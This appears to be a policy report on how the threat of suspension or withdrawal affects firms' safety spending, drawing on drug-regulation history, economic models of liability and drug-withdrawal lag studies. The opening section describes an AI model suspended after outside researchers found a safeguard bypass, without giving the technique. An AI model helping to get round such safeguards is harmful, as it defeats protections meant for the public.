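# How incident-triggered withdrawals shape developer incentives to invest in AI safety

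## What is an incident-triggered withdrawal?

The company Anthropic released its AI model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government put export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards, and Anthropic cut off access for every user. The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter to block the technique.

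An incident-triggered withdrawal is the removal of a product from the market after it has visibly failed. Regulators have pulled medicines this way for decades, and something similar has begun to happen to AI models. Companies know a withdrawal is possible, so the prospect can affect what they do long before anything goes wrong. It may lead them to build more carefully, but it may also lead them to look less hard for dangers, since a regulator cannot act on a danger that nobody has found. Suspensions of AI models are few and recent, and most of the evidence on which effect is stronger comes from medicines.

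### Incidents and the responses to them

In this report, an *incident* is an event in which a product causes harm or visibly shows that it could. An incident need not injure anyone, so the Amazon finding counts. It was a *safeguard bypass* (also called a jailbreak), a way of getting a model to do what its protections should block. When there is harm, someone has to establish that the product caused it, which is called *attribution*. The *lag* is the time between the first sign of harm and action by the regulator or the firm.

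The mildest common response is a *label change*, which adds a warning or restriction to a drug's official instructions while the drug stays on sale. A *boxed warning* is the most prominent safety warning on US drug labels. A *suspension* temporarily halts a product's sale or use, whether a regulator orders it or the developer chooses it. A *withdrawal* removes the product with no set return date. Suspensions and withdrawals can look much alike on the first day. On June 12, Fable 5's users had no return date to plan around, though it came back in less than three weeks.

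The federal definitions in eCFR's *General Provisions* limit the term *recall* to cases where a firm removes or corrects a marketed product that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers illegal and would otherwise take legal action against. The FDA grades recalls from Class I, where serious injury or death is reasonably probable, to Class III, where harm is unlikely. According to the FDA's *CDER 2007 Update*, the problem usually affects one or a few batches, whereas a drug that is unsafe in itself has to be taken off the market completely.

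In the same federal definitions, a "market withdrawal" is something trivial, such as routine stock rotation, but medical researchers use "withdrawal" to mean something much more serious. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) counts a drug as withdrawn if the firm pulled it voluntarily or a regulator revoked its licence. "Withdrawal" covers both cases here too.

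| Step | What happens to the drug | Who acts in the United States | Who acts in the European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label change | Stays on sale with a new warning or restriction | The firm, or the FDA by order since 2007 | The firm, or the Commission and member states after a safety review |
| Recall | The firm takes back or corrects defective stock | The firm, often under pressure from the FDA | The firm; national authorities can also prohibit supply |
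| Suspension | Sale or use stops for a time | The Secretary of Health and Human Services, in an emergency | A member state on its own territory, or the Commission |
| Withdrawal | Leaves the market with no date of return | The firm, or the FDA after offering a hearing | The firm, or the Commission and member states |

Regulators can skip steps on this ladder, and two regulators can respond to the same harm at different steps. The diabetes drug troglitazone left the UK market because of deaths from liver damage, Onakpoya and colleagues note, while the US first responded with a label change that called for closer liver monitoring.

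### Who acts in the United States

Before 2007, the FDA could request a safety warning on a drug's label but could not require one, according to its *Safety Labeling Changes* (2013). Firms usually negotiated over the wording, often for a long time. If the talks failed, the FDA could publicise the risk, bring an enforcement case over the deficient label, or start proceedings to take the drug off the market, which would have hurt the patients who were doing well on it. The first two options were weak, and the third was so drastic that a firm could reasonably guess the FDA would not use it.

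Congress changed this in September 2007. The FDA now sends the firm a letter with proposed wording, and the firm has 30 days to submit a new label or to argue that the drug does not need one. If the two disagree they have 30 days to talk, which the FDA can extend. The agency then has 15 days to issue an order, and the firm has 15 days to comply or 5 to appeal. Without an extension or an appeal, that comes to 90 days at most. The FDA expected to issue such orders rarely. Rare orders would not mean that the power is idle, because a firm that knows how the negotiation will end has little to gain from dragging it out. (The FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025), still a draft, will replace the 2013 guidance once the agency finalises it.)

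Recalls remain formally voluntary. The FDA has no general power to order one for a human drug, as it explains in *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements* (2010), but it can go to court to have the product seized or its sale stopped, and firms typically recall defective batches to avoid that. Congress has since given the FDA recall powers over controlled substances, which include opioids. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from March of that year, would extend those powers to all drugs. Official records also overstate how often firms act unprompted. If the FDA tells a firm that its product breaks the law, and the firm then recalls it without a specific request, the recall counts as "firm-initiated" under the federal rule reprinted on the regulations website CustomsMobile.

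Much the same happens with the most serious withdrawals. Under eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*, the FDA must give a firm notice and offer it a hearing before withdrawing a drug's approval against the firm's will. The FDA need only find, from new evidence taken together with the old, that the drug is "not shown to be safe"; it does not have to prove the drug dangerous. Alternatively, the FDA may tell the firm that the problem is serious enough for removal, and ask it to waive the hearing and take the drug off the market itself. If the firm agrees, it avoids a formal finding under the part of the rule that deals with failings such as poor records and misleading labels, and the FDA publishes a short notice with both sides' reasons. This arrangement is presumably of some value to a company that expects lawsuits.

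The government can suspend a drug's approval before holding a hearing only in an emergency. The Secretary of Health and Human Services may do so immediately on finding an "imminent hazard" to public health. The Secretary may not delegate this decision, according to the text of the drug statute in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), so the FDA cannot make it alone. For example, the Secretary suspended approval of the diabetes drug phenformin as an imminent hazard, and opponents challenged the suspension in court in 1977, in *Forsham v. Califano*.

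### Who acts in the European Union

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses drugs for the whole European Union but does not license or ban them. The European Commission makes those decisions for drugs with a central licence, and national authorities make them for the rest.

EMA's *Questions and answers* describes the EU's procedure for urgent drug safety problems, named after Article 107i of the EU's medicines directive. A review starts automatically when a member state or the Commission is considering suspending or revoking a drug's licence or banning its supply. It also starts when a firm tells them it has stopped selling a drug over safety concerns, which makes it harder to withdraw a drug quietly than in the United States. Once the data are in, EMA's safety committee has up to 60 days to make a recommendation, which can range from no action to a new study, a label change or revocation.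 A second body normally has up to 30 days to adopt its own position. The Commission then makes the binding decision, unless the drug has only national licences and the member states agree, in which case they make it.

Any member state can suspend the drug on its own territory at once, without waiting for this process, provided that it informs the others by the next working day. For drugs that have only a central licence, the Commission alone can open the equivalent review, according to EMA's *Questions and answers* on the "Article 20" procedure, but a member state may still suspend use in the meantime.

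Firms sometimes withdraw a product before a regulator finishes its review. When the safety committee issued its first recommendation under a new drug-monitoring law, it called for suspending a medicine for abnormal blood fats, and Merck moved to drop the drug before the final opinion, according to Pink Sheet's *Merck moves to drop drug*. Other reviews end in restrictions short of suspension or withdrawal. Tysabri, a multiple sclerosis drug, stayed on sale after a review of the brain infection PML, but patients at high risk of the infection were to continue only if the benefits outweighed the risks. The Commission made that outcome legally binding, according to EMA's *Tysabri*.

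The EU is replacing the laws behind these procedures. The new package enters into force on December 23, 2026, according to RAPS's *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). The law firm Osborne Clarke explains that the package replaces the directive and the regulation behind the powers above. But many of its provisions have a 24-month transition, according to the law firm Sidley's *EU Pharma Package* (2026), so the current procedures will probably remain in use for some time.

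### Approval, withdrawal and liability

Withdrawal is one of three ways to control a risky product. The others are *approval regulation*, under which a firm may not sell the product until a regulator has accepted evidence about it, and *liability*, under which a firm must pay for harm after a court finds it responsible. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) compares the three in a model that starts with a firm that earns the same profit whether its product turns out good or bad for society, because other people bear the damage. Without these controls, the firm would launch immediately and never withdraw. Each form of control changes the firm's behavior at a different moment and places a different burden on the state.

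Approval takes a lot of work from the regulator, who has to judge evidence about a product before the public has used it. It can also be slow. Henry and colleagues put the average time from pre-clinical testing to FDA approval at twelve years for a drug, while the Boeing 737 MAX had less than two years of tests. Some information also does not exist yet at that stage. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies this problem, in which the regulator learns more about the harm once the activity is under way, but undoing the activity is then costly.

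Under withdrawal regulation, the regulator accepts that drawback in exchange for the better information. It watches the product in use, revises its estimate of how likely the product is to be good, and orders it off the market when that estimate falls below a threshold. This requires surveillance, attribution and a willingness to act on incomplete evidence. The firm's penalty is the loss of future sales; withdrawal does not make it pay for harm already done.

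Liability requires a court and a victim who can prove the case, but no regulator. It takes effect last, often years after the harm. In the model, the firm pays a charge for each period a bad product stays on the market, so a large enough charge makes the firm withdraw the product on its own. Real firms have *limited liability*, meaning they cannot lose more than they own, so the charge for a very large harm may be much less than the damage.

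Most industries mix the three. According to Henry and colleagues, ordinary consumer products are governed almost entirely by liability. Aircraft face lenient certification, some surveillance and important liability, while drugs face strict clinical trials, some surveillance and only rare liability. "Rare" may be too strong for drugs in the United States. The Supreme Court held in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) that FDA approval does not protect a drug manufacturer from lawsuits under state law, although it had ruled the other way for medical devices a year earlier in *Riegel v. Medtronic*. An American drug company that weighs the threat of withdrawal is therefore usually weighing the threat of lawsuits too, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

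### What counts as investing in safety

*Safety investment* is the money, staff and computing power that a developer uses, or the delay it accepts, to prevent, find, disclose or repair dangers. These four activities respond to different things, so safety investment is not a single quantity that a threat of withdrawal raises or lowers.

Prevention happens before any incident. A drug maker pays for factory controls that keep every batch pure. Anthropic says it moved staff from other teams in the month before Fable 5's launch to double the number of people working on its safeguards. Search means looking for dangers that prevention missed, as when a drug company sponsors a safety study after approval, or when Anthropic set up a programme for outside researchers to submit bypasses. Disclosure means telling someone who can act on the finding. Drug firms send warning letters to doctors, and Anthropic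 has promised to notify the US government of significant bypasses. Repair follows disclosure. Examples are a safer formulation of a drug and the new filter for Fable 5, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also mistakenly blocks more harmless coding requests.

A threat of withdrawal gives a firm good reason to spend on prevention, but it can discourage the firm from looking for problems and disclosing them, because doing so produces the evidence regulators act on. A firm that tells a European authority it has halted sales over safety concerns starts a review of its own drug, and possibly of every similar drug on the market. Regulators can partly deter firms from staying silent. The FDA, for example, may withdraw approval from a firm that repeatedly or deliberately fails to keep or report its safety records, regardless of the drug's merits. But a penalty for hiding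 findings is hard to apply to a firm that never ran the study, and regulators have to suspect a problem before they can order one.

These questions would be easier to settle if outsiders could see what firms spend on safety, but company accounts seldom list it separately, and much of it has two purposes. A clinical trial tests both whether a drug works and whether it causes harm, and engineers who make an AI model more reliable may also be making it safer. When prevention succeeds, there is no incident to count. Firms and regulators also keep some records private. When the FDA demands a label change for a single drug, it treats its letter as confidential and publishes only the resulting label. Firms' public explanations can mislead too. European regulators withdrew the antidepressant nefazodone over liver damage, Onakpoya and colleagues report, while its manufacturer attributed the withdrawal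 to commercial reasons.

Researchers therefore use proxies for safety effort. Patents show where a firm is inventing, but they miss precautions that involve no invention, and a firm may patent a safer device mainly to win customers. Product filings, meaning applications to sell a new product or change an existing one, are public and dated, so they are convenient for comparing a firm before and after a recall. They show repairs to known faults better than the search for unknown ones. Staff numbers are a closer measure of effort, but they usually come from the company itself and lack detail. Anthropic, for example, reported a doubling without giving a headcount. Delay before launch is a real cost that outsiders can sometimes measure, but a product may be late because the firm was testing it or because it did not work.

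## How does the threat of suspension change what a developer spends on prevention?

A threat of suspension gives a firm a financial reason to prevent incidents. In a simple model from the economics of accidents, the firm spends on safety until another dollar would reduce its expected losses by less than a dollar. The threat can lead to a lot of prevention or none, depending on how likely the regulator is to act, how soon, and how much the firm would lose.

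### The basic model

Before releasing a product, a firm chooses an amount *s* to spend on preventing incidents. Spending more lowers the probability of an incident, *p*(*s*), but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before.

Only a share *a* of incidents end in attribution and suspension. A suspension costs the firm *L* in lost profit. Regulators also take time, and a loss that lies years ahead weighs less on a decision today, so a discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, shrinks the loss. The firm chooses *s* to make this total as small as possible:

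s + p(s)·a·d·L

The firm responds only to a·d·L, the penalty it expects from each incident, which does not include the harm to the public. A regulator who wants more prevention can trace more incidents, act faster or make suspensions more costly. Because the three terms multiply, even a very costly suspension has little effect if hardly any incidents lead to one.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and all amounts are in millions of dollars. Without any prevention, the probability of an incident is 20%, and each million the firm spends cuts the remaining probability by about a twentieth, so p(s) = 0.2·exp(−0.05s). A suspension costs the firm 1,000, and a quarter of incidents lead to one. An incident costs society 5,000. With this p(s), the firm's best choice is

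s = 20·ln(a·d·L / 100)

| Situation | Expected penalty per incident | Spending on prevention | Probability of an incident | Prevention plus expected harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of incidents lead to immediate suspension | 250 | 18 | 8% | 418 |
| A quarter lead to suspension six years later | 102 | 0.3 | almost 20% | 984 |
| Every incident leads to immediate suspension | 1,000 | 46 | 2% | 146 |
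| The firm bears the full cost to society | 5,000 | 78 | 0.4% | 98 |

The last row shows the efficient level of spending, where another million spent on prevention would reduce expected harm by exactly a million. In every other row, the firm spends much less than this.

Delay weakens the incentive to spend on prevention the most. At a discount rate of 15% a year, a dollar lost in six years counts as about 41 cents today. That cuts the expected penalty from $250 million to $102 million, which is barely enough to make the firm spend anything on prevention. The first million dollars of spending lowers the probability of an incident by about one percentage point, so it saves the firm about a hundredth of the expected penalty. If that penalty, a·d·L, is $100 million or less, even the first dollar costs more than it saves, and the firm spends nothing. Here a lag of just over six years is enough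 to reduce the penalty to that level, and lags of several years have been common for drugs. With immediate suspensions, the firm would spend nothing if only one incident in ten led to a suspension.

A discount rate of 15% is plausible but on the high side. In *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, Gormsen and Huber (2025) collected the rates that about 3,000 firms mentioned in calls with financial analysts. On average, these rates were 3 percentage points above the firms' cost of capital. Among US firms, the gap between the discount rate and the perceived cost of capital reached 5 points in 2020. The rates seem to guide real decisions, since firms that raised them invested less the following year. However, they apply to ordinary investment projects, and a firm might treat a regulatory penalty differently. At 10%, the firm in the example would spend about 6 despite the six-year delay, and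 the probability of an incident would fall to just under 15%. A long delay therefore always weakens the threat, but whether it eliminates the threat's effect depends on the firm's discount rate.

The model may understate the effect of delay for products with short commercial lives. It holds *L* fixed, but if a newer version will soon replace a product, the firm has little profit left to lose by the time a slow regulator suspends the old one, unless the suspension also covers the replacement.

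The model leaves out the reasons a firm has to prevent incidents even without a regulator. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses these for a company that provides an AI model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. When the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers, not the provider's. The provider can charge more for access to a safer model, but it does not capture the full value of its safety work, so it may invest too little. Because a suspension would harm the provider directly, the threat of one might reduce any underinvestment. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors, not catastrophes, so it offers little guidance on the incidents that would worry a regulator most.

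The formula also leaves out the search for dangers, which a firm may neglect in order to keep *a* low.

### When a firm cannot pay for the harm

Even if every incident led to immediate suspension, the firm in the example would spend 46 instead of the efficient 78, because it can lose only 1,000 while society loses 5,000. Lawsuits have the same weakness when the harm is more than the firm can pay.

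*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models an injurer who weighs the cost of care against the probability of an accident multiplied by the payment that would follow. This is the same calculation as above, with a court award in place of a suspension. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because they cannot lose the other $70,000. Injurers below a certain level of wealth take no care, and above that level their care rises with their wealth.

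Limited liability also affects which risks firms take on. In one of Shavell's examples, an electric utility with assets of $100 million considers building a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage. The utility may spend too little on safety, and it may build a plant that it would have rejected if it had to cover the whole loss.

The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where a firm that causes harm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Meeting the standard removes all of the firm's liability, rather than just making an accident less likely, so even a firm that could not pay for all the harm may find it worthwhile to take the required care. This works only if a court can tell how much care the firm took.

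Compulsory insurance is another remedy. A firm that must insure against the full harm pays for the risk through its premiums, whether or not an accident happens. If the insurer can observe the firm's precautions and set premiums accordingly, the firm has reason to take the right amount of care. Otherwise, insurance weakens that incentive, because a fully insured firm no longer risks even its own assets. Regulators could instead require a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that this may shut out some firms that ought to be in the business.

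To assess which AI developers have this problem, Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether they could pay damages of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks.) Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could clearly have paid, but many of the start-ups plausibly could not. Trout warned that the start-ups' finances were volatile, so the list of firms that could not pay has probably changed since those 2025 figures.

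Trout also reports that studies of environmental damage find strong evidence that firms take less care when they cannot pay for the damage. However, a firm near bankruptcy may spend more on care, because the money would otherwise go to its victims. This effect matters little when accidents are improbable.

The harm from an AI disaster could exceed the $20 billion limit on insurance. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in October 2026 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). No developer could pay for a disaster on that scale, and no suspension could hurt a developer as much as the disaster would hurt everyone else.

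### Why losing future profit can deter

Trout mainly objects that the standard model counts only what a firm owns today and leaves out the profits it expects to earn. The difference is large for AI start-ups. Trout puts OpenAI's 2024 revenue at $3.7 billion and cites an estimate that it lost $5 billion that year, yet investors valued the company at $300 billion in March 2025, almost entirely because of profits they expected it to earn later. A court or regulator would struggle to collect those future profits as a fine, but a regulator can stop the firm from earning them, so a suspension can deter a firm that has too little money for a fine to work.

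Fines can also put a firm's future profits at stake. A firm can sell shares or borrow against its prospects to pay a fine, and Trout thinks OpenAI and Anthropic might have managed this. If a fine is large enough to bankrupt a company, its owners lose their future profits too. But investors may refuse to put in more money just after a disaster, and much of a start-up's value lies in its ideas and staff, which creditors cannot easily seize and sell. Suspension therefore has the greatest advantage over fines when a firm has excellent prospects but few assets that creditors could seize.

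*Punish Underperformance with Suspension*, by Cao, Sun and Tian, studies this kind of penalty in employment. Their example is a sales agent who has no savings to pay a fine. The employer can suspend the agent without pay for a while, which hurts because it delays all the agent's expected future earnings. The delay hurts more if the agent is less patient than the employer. Dismissal is a harsher threat but costs the employer more, especially if a replacement is hard to find. In the best contract that includes suspensions, each one lasts for the same fixed time before the agent returns to work.

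### Rare accidents and hidden care

The basic model treats prevention as a single decision before launch, but a firm has to keep taking care for years, and outsiders often cannot see whether it does. Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2010), in *Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, model this situation with industrial accidents and bank losses in mind. An agent runs a risky business, and a principal, who could be an investor, an insurer or society at large, sets the terms. For AI, the agent would be the developer and the principal would be a regulator acting for the public.

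The business earns a steady profit but occasionally suffers a large, unpredictable loss. Taking care makes these losses rarer but doesn't eliminate them. The agent can't afford to cover them, so the principal does. The principal can observe the losses but not whether the agent takes care, and the agent benefits from neglecting it, for example by saving money or effort.

What the principal can take away is the agent's *stake*, meaning the value today of everything the agent expects to gain from the business in the future. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that neglect saves a firm $2 million a year and raises the yearly chance of an accident from 5% to 10%. Neglect then adds five percentage points to the yearly chance of punishment. For care to be the better choice, 5% of the punishment has to be at least $2 million, so each accident must reduce the firm's stake by at least $40 million.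 Biais and colleagues write this minimum as

b = B / Δλ

where B is what the agent gains from neglect and Δλ is the increase in the accident rate that neglect causes. Both B and b are for a business of a given size, and they grow in proportion to it. The size of the harm determines whether care is worth having, but it does not enter the minimum punishment. What matters more is how closely accidents depend on care. If careful firms have accidents almost as often as careless ones, Δλ is small and the punishment has to be very large.

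The principal does best by imposing the mildest punishment that keeps the agent careful. A harsher one would use up part of the stake that the principal needs to punish the next accident.

A careful firm will sometimes suffer this punishment too. With a 5% risk each year, the firm in the example has a 63% chance of at least one accident in twenty years, even if it always takes full precautions. The regulator cannot excuse it for bad luck, because a careless firm would offer the same excuse, and a firm that expected forgiveness would not spend the $2 million on prevention. Better inspection could make the system fairer by showing regulators how much care each firm took, so that they could punish neglect directly and leave unlucky firms alone.

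After a loss, the agent goes on probation. Pay stops, and the agent's stake grows again for as long as no further loss occurs. Once the stake is large enough the business may expand, and pay resumes only when it is larger still. Expansion has to wait because a larger business offers more to gain from neglect, so the agent needs more to lose before it is safe to allow. (If expansion is very cheap, it can continue throughout.)

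The threat of suspension weakens when accidents come close together. Suppose the firm's stake is $100 million and the regulator takes $40 million of it after each accident. Two accidents in quick succession leave $20 million, so the regulator can no longer threaten to take $40 million. The firm then has so little left to lose that neglecting prevention becomes the better choice.

Biais and colleagues solve this by shrinking the business. At half its former size, the firm gains half as much from neglect, so a punishment of 20 is enough, and the firm still has a stake of 20 to lose. In general, the principal downsizes the business after a loss if the firm's stake just before the loss was less than twice the minimum punishment (80 in the example). A firm that discounts the future at 15% a year would need about 1.6 years without an accident to rebuild its stake from 60 to 80.

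The best contract partially downsizes the business and closes it outright with probability zero, whereas withdrawal is usually understood to mean that a regulator removes the whole product. Partial downsizing keeps the agent careful while preserving as much of a profitable business as possible. Repeated losses can still shrink the business to almost nothing, and one that can grow only slowly may eventually dwindle away even if its managers always take care.

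Downsizing is less certain to work on an AI developer. Biais and colleagues assume that the gain from neglect shrinks in proportion to the business, which makes sense for a company with many plants, since each plant needs its own inspections. Much of the safety work on an AI model happens once, before release, and costs about the same whether the model will have a thousand users or a million. A limit on users would then reduce the developer's profit without reducing what it saves by neglecting safety. The regulator might have to choose between closing the business and tolerating neglect it cannot deter. Stopping a developer from running one of its several models would be more like closing one of several plants.

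The paper treats the contract as a possible regulatory tool. It supports rules that tie the size of a bank's business to its capital, but adds that regulators should also make managers' pay depend on a long safety record and cut that pay after large losses. An earlier version, *Accident Risk, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2008), applies the same idea to an insurance policy. After each accident, the firm pays the minimum punishment from its own reserves as a deductible, and the insurer covers the rest of the cost. If the reserves fall too low, the policy requires the firm to shrink.

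It seems sensible to consider managers as well as firms. Pommey (2026) shows that how a regulator divides a penalty among the people responsible matters when they cannot afford to pay it, which is an exception to the standard result in economics that the division makes no difference.

### Will the regulator carry out the threat?

These results depend on the regulator carrying out its threat. Biais and colleagues assume that both sides can fully commit to a long-term contract, and Cao and colleagues assume something similar about the employer. This assumption is standard in such models and makes the mathematics manageable, but it is hard to accept for a real regulator.

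Once an accident has happened, punishing the firm cannot undo it, and shrinking a profitable business leaves both the principal and the firm worse off. In the model, the principal also has good reason to believe that the firm was careful, because the contract made care the better choice. Both sides would therefore gain by agreeing to drop the punishment, but a firm that expects this has no reason to take care.

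In the worked example, the threat weakens quickly if the firm doubts that the regulator will act. Suppose suspension would be immediate, but the firm sees only a 50% chance that the regulator will impose it. The expected penalty falls from 250 to 125, and spending on prevention falls from 18 to about 4.5. If the firm puts the chance at 40% or lower, it spends nothing on prevention.

Firms have had reason to doubt that a regulator would carry out its threat, as drug companies did in label disputes with the FDA before 2007. A regulator could be just as reluctant to suspend an AI model that many businesses rely on every day. In Cao and colleagues' model, when the agent's work is valuable enough, the employer's best contract never suspends the agent. Trout describes a related problem called "charity hazard", in which a firm worries less about disaster because it expects the government to rescue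 it.

A smaller penalty may deter more if firms find it easier to believe. In the example, the firm spends about 4.5 on prevention if a quarter of incidents reliably lead to a suspension that costs it 500. It spends nothing if the penalty is a withdrawal that costs it 1,000 but that the regulator would carry out in only a tenth of those cases. Penalties can also rise with the evidence. In *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (2022), a model of a supervisor and a worker, the worker loses their licence after one strong sign of malpractice but is suspended for weak signs only when there are many. That model also assumes full commitment, but a regulator would probably find it easier to keep a promise of brief suspensions than one of permanent bans.

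The Fable 5 case gives this some support. Other developers now have reason to think that a government will suspend a leading model briefly, but they have learned much less about whether it would keep one off the market permanently.

Commitment also means leaving a firm alone when it has had no incident. In its October 2026 filing, Anthropic warned investors that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. Companies list many remote risks in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence that this will happen. But if developers expect punishment for reasons unrelated to incidents, they will have less reason to prevent incidents, because prevention benefits them only by making punishment less likely. Suppose the firm in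 the worked example faces a 10% chance of immediate suspension if it has no incident and a 25% chance if it has one. It would spend about 8 on prevention instead of 18, and the probability of an incident would rise from 8% to 13%, even though the firm would face a much higher overall risk of suspension.

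## How long does it take to withdraw a harmful drug?

In the worked example, a lag of just over six years was enough to stop a firm spending anything on prevention. The median lag in the largest study of drug withdrawals is also six years. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched regulators' websites, World Health Organization lists and the medical literature for prescription drugs that firms or regulators had withdrawn over side effects. Nearly all the withdrawals they found took place between 1953 and 2013. For each drug, they measured the lag from the year someone first reported the side effect to the year any country first withdrew the drug.

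The time between report and withdrawal varied widely. For the middle half of the products, it was between 1 and 15 years. Many of the slowest cases were old drugs, some of them on sale long before modern drug regulation. Among drugs launched after 1960, the median lag was three years and the middle half took between 0 and 8, where 0 means the report and the withdrawal came in the same calendar year.

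### Detection and action

A harmful drug stays on the market until someone reports the side effect, and then until someone acts on the report. The wait for a first report seems to have become shorter. Among drugs launched after 1960, the first report appeared a median of four years after launch, and it tended to appear sooner for newer drugs. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that monitoring has improved and that new drugs may now reach more patients early on. The time from first report to withdrawal did not shorten consistently for drugs launched after 1960. Drugs whose side effects were reported quickly were not withdrawn any faster after the report.

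The list of withdrawals probably exaggerates the improvement in detection. It ends in 2013, so a drug launched in 2005 could appear only if it was withdrawn within about eight years. This makes both stages look shorter for newer drugs than they really are. Because this bias favours finding progress, the lack of progress in the second stage is more convincing.

More encouragingly, from 1985 onwards, over 80% of withdrawals in the study came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half for all 462 products. If 1985 is the year of launch, like the dates in the paper's graphs, the same bias explains some of the difference.

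Regulators may also be waiting for better evidence than they used to. For 71% of the products, the best evidence before the withdrawal was case reports, in which doctors describe individual patients who fell ill after taking a drug. Randomized trials were the best evidence for 6%, and systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies, for 1%. Case reports were the main evidence for 85% of the withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s, but for 64% of those launched in the 1990s and 35% of those launched from 2000 to 2008, although the last group contains only 26 drugs.

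A doctor can publish a case report soon after seeing a patient, but one case rarely proves that the drug was responsible. A trial can identify the cause much more reliably, but it can take years. In their earlier study of drugs linked to deaths, Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that waiting for further studies may partly explain why withdrawals have not become faster. They recommend that regulators consider suspending a drug during those studies. Similarly, the multiple sclerosis drug Tysabri left the market after patients died and later returned with safeguards.

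### Why other studies find shorter lags

The same three researchers have published three studies of withdrawal, and their results look inconsistent until one compares what each study measured.

| Products studied | Start of the lag | End of the lag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 462 withdrawn over any side effect | First report of the side effect | First withdrawal in any country | Median of 6 years, or 3 for drugs launched after 1960 |
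| 95 withdrawn at least partly because of deaths | First reported death | First withdrawal in any country | 38% within 1 year, 47% after more than 2 years (81 drugs launched after 1950) |
| 40 withdrawn worldwide | First published report of the side effect | Worldwide withdrawal | Median of 1 year |

The study of deaths measures the lag from a later point, the first reported death. Patients may suffer a side effect for years before anyone reports a death from it, and a death puts more pressure on everyone to act. Even so, nearly half of the study's drugs launched after 1950 were not withdrawn anywhere until more than two years after the first reported death, and Onakpoya and colleagues found that this delay had not shortened over 60 years.

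When patients died at normal doses, the first withdrawal came four years later on average, compared with 13 years for overdoses. The longest lag in the study was for the sedative phenobarbital. A doctor reported a fatal poisoning in 1929, and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1985. A lag like that is weak evidence of how quickly regulators respond to an unexpected danger, since a drug that is reasonably safe when taken as directed can still kill in an overdose.

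The third study, *Worldwide withdrawal of medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016), covers only drugs launched since 1950, which excludes the very old products that lengthen the lags in the larger study. It also counts a drug only if the firm or a regulator stated that it was being withdrawn from every market where it was sold. Only one of the 71 drugs withdrawn between 1950 and 1979 met this requirement, compared with about 14% of those withdrawn since.

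The firm acted first in 27 of these 40 cases and regulators did in seven, although some of the firms may have been anticipating a regulator's order. The firms' role may be one reason for the short lag, because a firm can stop selling a drug everywhere at once, whereas a regulator can act only in its own territory. By the end, nobody was defending the drug in any country, so these cases were probably also clearer than most, and the one-year median would be a poor guide to a disputed withdrawal. Even among these cases, the lag varied widely. Aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during surgery, left the market 43 years after the first report of the severe allergic reactions that led to its withdrawal.

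### Differences between countries

Most withdrawals are not worldwide. Of the 462 products in the largest study, 43 left every market and 179 left the market in only one country. The remaining 240 left the market in two or more countries, but not in all of them.

These figures may overstate how much regulators disagree, because Onakpoya and colleagues did not know where each drug had been sold. Some of the 179 may have been sold in only one country. The study of deaths provides firmer evidence of disagreement. At least 16 of its 95 drugs remained on sale in some countries after at least two others had withdrawn them.

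The painkiller metamizole is an extreme case. The first reported death dates from 1952, but no country withdrew the drug until Norway and Sweden did so in 1974. Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999. Onakpoya and colleagues report that it stayed on sale elsewhere with changes to its label.

Wealthy countries with well-funded regulators disagree too. In 2002, Sidney Wolfe, a US doctor at the campaign group Public Citizen and co-author of a new study of drug warnings, listed three drugs that other countries had withdrawn for safety reasons but that Americans could still buy. One was the antibiotic trovafloxacin, which another country had withdrawn in June 1999 after nine patients with liver damage died or needed transplants. The FDA eventually withdrew it, according to *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026).

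Withdrawals are least common in Africa. Excluding worldwide withdrawals, Onakpoya and colleagues counted 63 products withdrawn in at least one of Africa's 54 countries and 309 in at least one of Europe's 50. African countries also usually took longer than European or North American countries to act after the first report. The researchers cite World Health Organization figures showing that 39% of African countries lacked adequate regulatory capacity and only 4% had even moderately developed systems for monitoring drug safety. A firm that sells in many countries therefore faces many separate threats of withdrawal, and some of them are very weak.

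### Warnings are much more common than withdrawals

The studies discussed so far look back at drugs that were withdrawn. Other studies follow every drug approved in a certain period, which shows how often approved drugs turn out to have safety problems.

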